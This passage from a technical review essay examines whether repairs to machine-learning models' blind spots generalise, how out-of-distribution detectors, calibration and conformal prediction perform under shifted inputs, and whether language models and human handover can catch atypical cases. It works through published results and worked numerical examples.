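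Gao and colleagues also checked whether the repair had caused new errors elsewhere. The classifier had often mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, and a crude repair might have made it stop recognising consommé. Across 19 related topics, accuracy was 91.3% before the repair and 91.9% after. But the experiment covered six kinds of object, one large model and one round of repair, and they warn that smaller models may forget more.

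Results are less reassuring when developers train on a checklist. HateCheck is a set of 3,728 short texts for testing hate-speech detectors, with 29 kinds of test grouped into 11 classes, such as negation. For *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT models on some kinds of test and held back others. The models improved on a held-back kind if they had trained on others from the same class. They did not improve when the whole class was held back, and they got worse at classifying ordinary tweets.

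*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) repeated the experiment with CheckList's tests for three tasks. The table shows results for models trained on a mixture of ordinary examples and test cases. The score is the harmonic mean of ordinary accuracy and the share of tests passed, so both must be high for a model to score well.

| Task | Without test cases in training | Kinds of test used in training | Held-back kinds of test | Held-back classes of test |
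|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

After the repair, only the sentiment model did better on held-back classes. Judged by the third column alone, the repair worked very well on all three tasks, but that column contains new test cases of kinds the model had been trained on.

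Leaving ordinary examples out of the second stage of training could sharply reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary data. One reading model's rate of exact answers on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, though it did well on the kinds of test it had trained on.

Retesting on the same checklist makes a repair look better than it is, because test cases from a template share wording as well as the ability they are meant to test. If every negation test has the form "I didn't love the food", a model can pass all of them by treating "didn't" as a sign of a negative review. It will then misjudge "I didn't regret going". New sentences from the same template would not reveal this flaw, since the shortcut works on them too.

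Chance can also make a repair look better than it is. A slice that looked weak only through bad luck will usually look better on fresh cases, even if nobody has changed the model. A fair test therefore compares the old and repaired models on the same fresh cases, as Gao and colleagues did.

### Repairs that expose another shortcut

A repair can work as intended and still make some cases worse. Li and colleagues made UrbanCars, a dataset in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.6% on the usual mix. It was about 15 points lower when only the background was unusual, 11 points lower when only the object was, and 69 points lower when both were.

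The team then balanced the training data for the second object but not for the background, as a developer who had noticed only one of the shortcuts would. An unusual object no longer reduced accuracy, but an unusual background now reduced it by 60 points, almost four times as much as before.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains mathematically how a repair can hurt some cases. In a simplified model, the real feature and each shortcut add their weight to the score if they point to the right answer and subtract it if they point to the wrong one. Suppose the car has a weight of 2, the background 1.5 and the object 3.

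| Case | Score before repair | Score after removing the background shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Only the object is unusual | 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5 (right) | 2 − 3 = −1 (wrong) |
| Both are unusual | 2 − 1.5 − 3 = −2.5 (wrong) | 2 − 3 = −1 (wrong) |

Removing the background shortcut brings the worst case closer to the right answer, but it makes another answer wrong because the background had been compensating for the misleading object. Removing the object shortcut too would make every score positive. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as developers remove more shortcuts, although accuracy can fall for particular groups.

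Developers who know about both shortcuts can do much better. Li and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each type of alteration to the pictures, such as swapped backgrounds or objects, and combined the layers' predictions. The loss of accuracy when both features were unusual shrank from 69 points to 6, while ordinary accuracy fell by about one point.

Alavi also tested a procedure that uses a model's mistakes to propose shortcuts, edits them out of the training pictures and retrains the model. When it could choose from a library of exact edits, it beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. When AI tools had to generate the edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. Automatic checking of the edits is a weak point. In one simulation with otherwise clean data, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group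 accuracy to zero, though a penalty on large weights made the method more tolerant of bad edits.

### The inspectors' reply and a fairer test

Advocates of inspection can reply that a tool's suggestions are only a starting point. Checking a description on 40 new pictures takes little effort, so it matters little that a quarter of the suggestions are wrong. Finding half of a model's blind spots is better than finding none, and repeated rounds can catch the faults that a repair introduces, as they did for AdaTest's users. This argument is convincing about false alarms but less so about missed failures, because further rounds help only if the inspector eventually searches in the right place.

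None of these experiments followed a repaired model through months of use and later updates, so they cannot show whether repairs last under those conditions. A better test would start with pairs of identical models. One team would inspect and repair one copy, while another team spent the same time and money collecting more varied training data for the other. Both models would then go into use, and people who did not know which was which would record their failures for a year. They would also test both models on fresh examples of each repaired fault, on related cases and on ordinary data, and repeat these tests after every update.

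If the inspected models in the trial had clearly fewer serious failures, that would show inspection is useful even when its list of faults is incomplete. If they improved only on the faults the inspectors reported, developers would be better off spending the money on data. For failures as rare as one in 100,000 inputs, the trial would need millions of inputs, so companies with large deployments would have to run it or share their records.

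## Can a system recognise atypical inputs?

A weakness that inspectors missed does less harm if the system detects unusual inputs and passes them to a person. A speech recogniser, for example, could transfer an Austrian caller to a human agent instead of guessing the words. To do this, the system needs a signal that separates the inputs it will get wrong from those it can handle. Researchers have mostly worked on a slightly different task, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs that do not resemble the training data. Tamang and colleagues argue that a model should keep working when a familiar thing looks different, but refuse when it encounters a new kind of thing.

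### Four common scores

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Four common scores work on a trained classifier without retraining it. The classifier gives each class c a number z_c, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities p_c by dividing each e^(z_c) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. In the table, h is the list of features that the network passes to its last layer, μ_c is the average of h over training examples of class c, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes.

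| Detector | Score | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | $\max_c p_c$ | Low |
| Energy | $-\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}$ | High |
| Mahalanobis distance to training features | $\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$ | High |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from h to its k-th closest training example | High |

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their size. With two classes, logits of 10 and 8 give a highest probability of 88%, and so do logits of 3 and 1. The energies are −10.1 and −3.1, so the second input is more unusual by the energy score but not by the highest probability.

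The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If features vary independently, a feature 4 units from its class average adds 1 to the score when its standard deviation is 4, but 16 when its standard deviation is 1. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of each class, but the system has to store the training features.

### False alarms when atypical inputs are rare

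The usual measure of a detector's performance is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random atypical input a higher suspicion score than a random typical one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose three typical inputs have suspicion scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two atypical ones have scores of 3 and 9. The atypical input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

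AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a company using the detector has to pick one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95, is the share of typical inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the atypical ones.

Even a fairly low rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are atypical, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 20%. It flags 95 of the 100 atypical inputs and 1,980 of the 9,900 typical ones, or 2,075 in all. The probability that a flagged input is atypical is

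$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.20}\approx 0.046$$

so about one flag in 22 is right. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

The detector may still be worth having. With it, a team that can reliably check any input checks 2,075 inputs instead of 10,000, but misses five atypical ones. At 30 seconds per input, the work takes 17 hours instead of 83. A company needs to know how common atypical inputs are to do this calculation, and it usually doesn't know that before release.

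### Near and far cases

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under the same conditions, dividing the atypical pictures into near and far cases. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near cases are photographs of other kinds of object, and far cases include handwritten digits and textures. The last row of the table shows ASH, a method that removes and rescales some of the network's internal signals before computing a score.

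| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No method was best on every dataset; ASH was the best of these five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The difference between near and far results on ImageNet is partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues sorted those test sets by how difficult they were for detectors.

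Detectors with these scores would still raise many false alarms in use. If the suspicion scores of typical and atypical inputs follow bell curves of equal width, ASH's 95.7% means that detecting 95% of atypical inputs would also flag about a fifth of typical ones, as in the example above. Its 78.2% on near cases corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 71%, so the same team would have to check about 7,100 of its 10,000 inputs.

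Zhang and colleagues then added damaged, restyled and newly collected pictures of ImageNet's own categories and counted them as typical, because a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog. The AUROC of the highest class probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near cases and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones. Detectors often flagged a picture as a new kind of object when only its appearance had changed. But the classifier labelled only 54% of the enlarged typical set correctly, so many of these false alarms would have stopped a wrong answer, which a user who wants to avoid mistakes might welcome.

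A detector that recognises atypical inputs may still fail to recognise a classifier's mistakes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. GRAM, a detector that compares statistics from many layers of the network, separated typical from atypical pictures with an AUROC of about 90%, but on typical pictures it was no better than chance at separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the classifier's highest class probability to separate right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 85%.

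The same experiment tested whether detectors work better on more accurate classifiers. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, about 76%, and then declined slightly. The correlation above that level was only −0.08, so extra accuracy probably stopped helping rather than doing harm. The best detector depended heavily on how the classifier had been trained, and Krumpl and colleagues recommend testing detectors on several models.

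Newer detectors still have this problem. *RankOOD* (2025) reports the second-best result on far cases for CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 83.6% and an FPR@95 of 47.4%. At that false-positive rate, only 2% of flags would be right in the example with 10,000 inputs. Results on text can be much better. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 96.4% for inputs and outputs of a summarising model.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

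Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to distance or probability scores will fix them, because neither gives the probability that an input came from a different source from the training data. Distance scores measure whether the input has unusual features, and probability scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class fits.

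Features can fail to reveal atypical inputs. In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the two had almost the same features. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%. Probabilities fail in the opposite direction, by making typical pictures that contain several objects look atypical. The classifier rightly spreads its probabilities over several labels, and scores based on this uncertainty separated such pictures from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

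Li and colleagues also estimated the best result any distance score could reach by training a simple classifier on features from both sources, labelled by source. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large pretrained image model, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 95% on their hard test of new classes. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, a classifier also trained with source labels did no better than chance on three of five tasks. A better score cannot help on those three tasks because the features do not contain the necessary information.

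Modelling the inputs directly does not solve the problem either. Suppose typical inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and atypical ones come from a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers −2 and 2 are equally rare among typical inputs. But 2 is about seven times as probable under the atypical curve as under the typical one, while −2 is about 400 times as probable under the typical curve as under the atypical one. A detector based only on the typical curve must treat the two numbers alike.

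Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved a related result in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* If typical and atypical inputs may overlap, no learner that sees only typical data can get close to the best possible detector for every kind of atypical data. Suppose typical inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally common. In one case, the atypical inputs are 11 to 20, and the best detector accepts 7. In another, every atypical input is a 7 and half of all inputs are atypical, so the best detector rejects 7. The training data are identical in both cases, so no learner can choose correctly in both.

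Detection is provably impossible in general for model families of limited complexity, even when typical and atypical inputs do not overlap. It becomes possible under certain restrictions, for example when there are finitely many possible inputs and the model family is rich enough. This result therefore rules out a universal detector, but not one built for a particular camera in a particular factory.

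One reply to the critics is that some reported failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector with an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The supposedly new class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. After he removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. Faulty tests are only a partial explanation, however, since in his corrected tests a classifier trained on labelled examples of typical and atypical data still outperformed the detectors trained only on typical data.

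Another approach is to give the detector labelled examples of atypical data. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), detectors given such examples tend to do better, but they need complete and accurate data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Training a network to be unsure about a broad set of unrelated pictures also reduced its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar things by more than 10%.

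Li and colleagues are right that a good benchmark result gives no assurance about a new kind of input. But a detection score that doesn't directly measure whether an input is atypical can still be useful if it usually separates atypical inputs from typical ones, as it did on many far cases. A company has to check this on the inputs it expects, and near cases deserve the most attention because they are the easiest to miss.

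### Confidence as shift grows

A system could ignore where an input came from and simply hand over whenever it is unsure. That works if its confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts answers into groups B_s of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_s\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_s)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_s)\big|$$

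where N is the total number of answers.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured this error on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 16 kinds of damage at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the damage increased. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides all logits by a constant chosen on ordinary validation data. It worked well on ordinary pictures but poorly on badly damaged ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, degraded least, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the size of a single network did not help.

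*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, whereas older networks tended to be overconfident. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

Part of this improvement is luck, because a drop in accuracy can cancel out underconfidence. A model that is right 90% of the time but only 80% confident becomes better calibrated if harder pictures lower its accuracy to 80% and its confidence stays the same, although it now makes twice as many mistakes. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removes this buffer against falling accuracy. On the two strongest levels of damage, one of the newer models was worse calibrated with temperature scaling than with no correction. Hekler and colleagues also found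 that the ranking of designs changed on medical images.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners and new countries (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025). Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of the fine-tuned models were the best calibrated. For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures to the data used for calibration improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on ordinary data.

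Ovadia and colleagues' warning about temperature scaling still holds. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), temperature scaling barely changed one model's calibration error on cloudy satellite pictures, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

### Answering only when confident

Selective prediction means that a model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. The number of inputs it declines to answer is a poor warning sign, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is confident about 800 of 1,000 ordinary inputs and gets 98% of those right, but would get only 70% of the other 200 right. If it declines those 200, its error rate on the inputs it answers is 2%, compared with 7.6% if it answered all 1,000. Then the inputs change, and the model is confident about 700 of 1,000 but right on only 85% of them. It declines 100 more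 inputs than before, yet its error rate on the rest rises to 15%.

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee, and it does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. The model returns a set of answers instead of one:

1. The developer holds back n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. The developer gives each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
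3. For a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest.
4. For a new input, the model returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. There is therefore a probability of at least 90% that it falls within the first 90 places and the right answer is in the set, which is called the coverage guarantee. If the threshold is 0.8, the model returns every answer with a probability of at least 20%. An X-ray with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 35% for healthy and 10% for fluid would get a set of two answers, pneumonia and healthy, which the system can use as a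 trigger to call a doctor.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 1% of them are atypical, all their prediction sets could omit the right answer, and coverage would still be 90% if it were 90.9% on the rest. The guarantee fails if the new inputs come from a different source, because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019) repaired this for covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. They weight the held-back examples as a developer would when retraining for such a shift, by w(x), the new probability divided by the old, and choose the threshold by weight instead of by counting:

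$$\hat q(x)=\min\left\{q:\ \frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q}w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x)}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\right\}$$

Here s_i is the score of example i, and x is the new input.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-back pictures show daylight and 100 show night, and 45 of the day pictures and 55 of the night pictures score above the threshold. The sets miss the right answer for those 100 pictures, so coverage is 90%. If half of the new pictures show night, the sets miss the right answer for 5% of day pictures and 55% of night ones, and coverage falls to 70%. The repair gives each held-back night picture a weight of 5 and each day picture 0.56, then raises the threshold until only 10% of the total weight lies above it. This makes the sets larger and returns coverage to 90%.

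An input with a very large weight gets a set containing every possible answer, which amounts to a refusal. But the developer has to know the weights. Like reweighted training, this correction helps when familiar conditions become more common but not when a new one appears.

### Language models and unanswerable questions

An atypical input to a language model may be a fluent question that has no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of such questions, including some that lacked necessary information, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Careful instructions helped, but the researchers did not think this solved the underlying problem. Newer models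 have since replaced those tested, so the figures may no longer apply.

One likely cause of guessing is the way developers reward answers. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn nothing, guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a penalty of three points.

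A system with a clear subject can more easily decline questions that fall outside it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) tests whether a question fits the documents that a question-answering system draws on. Across 16 subjects, a simple geometric rule using about seven numbers per question was right 90.9% of the time on average, and a classifier using about 140 numbers was right 95.1% of the time. Neither method checks whether the documents contain an answer to a question that fits them.

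*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) warns that detectors that use a language model's internal features can rate unusual inputs as more familiar than ordinary ones, and recommends using them only after testing on the actual task. Confidence estimates seem more promising. Under a change of language, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) achieved a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities, although the method's formal guarantee no longer applied.

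### Handing over to a person

When a system relies on handover, ISO/IEC's 2025 draft allows an evaluator to test the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead of the model's own answers. The draft describes OOD detection as flagging inputs that are completely outside the system's input distribution, the kind detectors already handle best. A detector could pass a test on such inputs and still miss a rare condition inside the domain of use, such as loud voices behind the speaker.

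Even with a good detector, a handover also depends on whether the operator responds carefully and in time. An operator who finds that 21 of every 22 alarms are false may stop checking them closely. A driverless car at 100 kilometres an hour travels almost 280 metres in the ten seconds a person might need to understand the situation. An evaluator should therefore test the detector, the operator and the time available together.

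A trial could settle whether handover works for a given use. The company would fix the detector and its threshold in advance, then run the system on inputs that include rare conditions, near cases and far cases in realistic proportions. It would count the errors that remain after operators have dealt with the flagged inputs. For comparison, it would hand over the same number of inputs chosen at random, and the same number of those on which the model was least confident. If the detector left far fewer serious errors than either method, and the error rate on the inputs it let through stayed below the agreed limit when conditions changed, the company could rely on handover for those conditions. If it did no better than choosing by lowest confidence, a separate detector would add nothing. The trial would have to include conditions that the detector's designers had not seen, because a detector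 tuned to the test would pass even if it could not recognise anything new.
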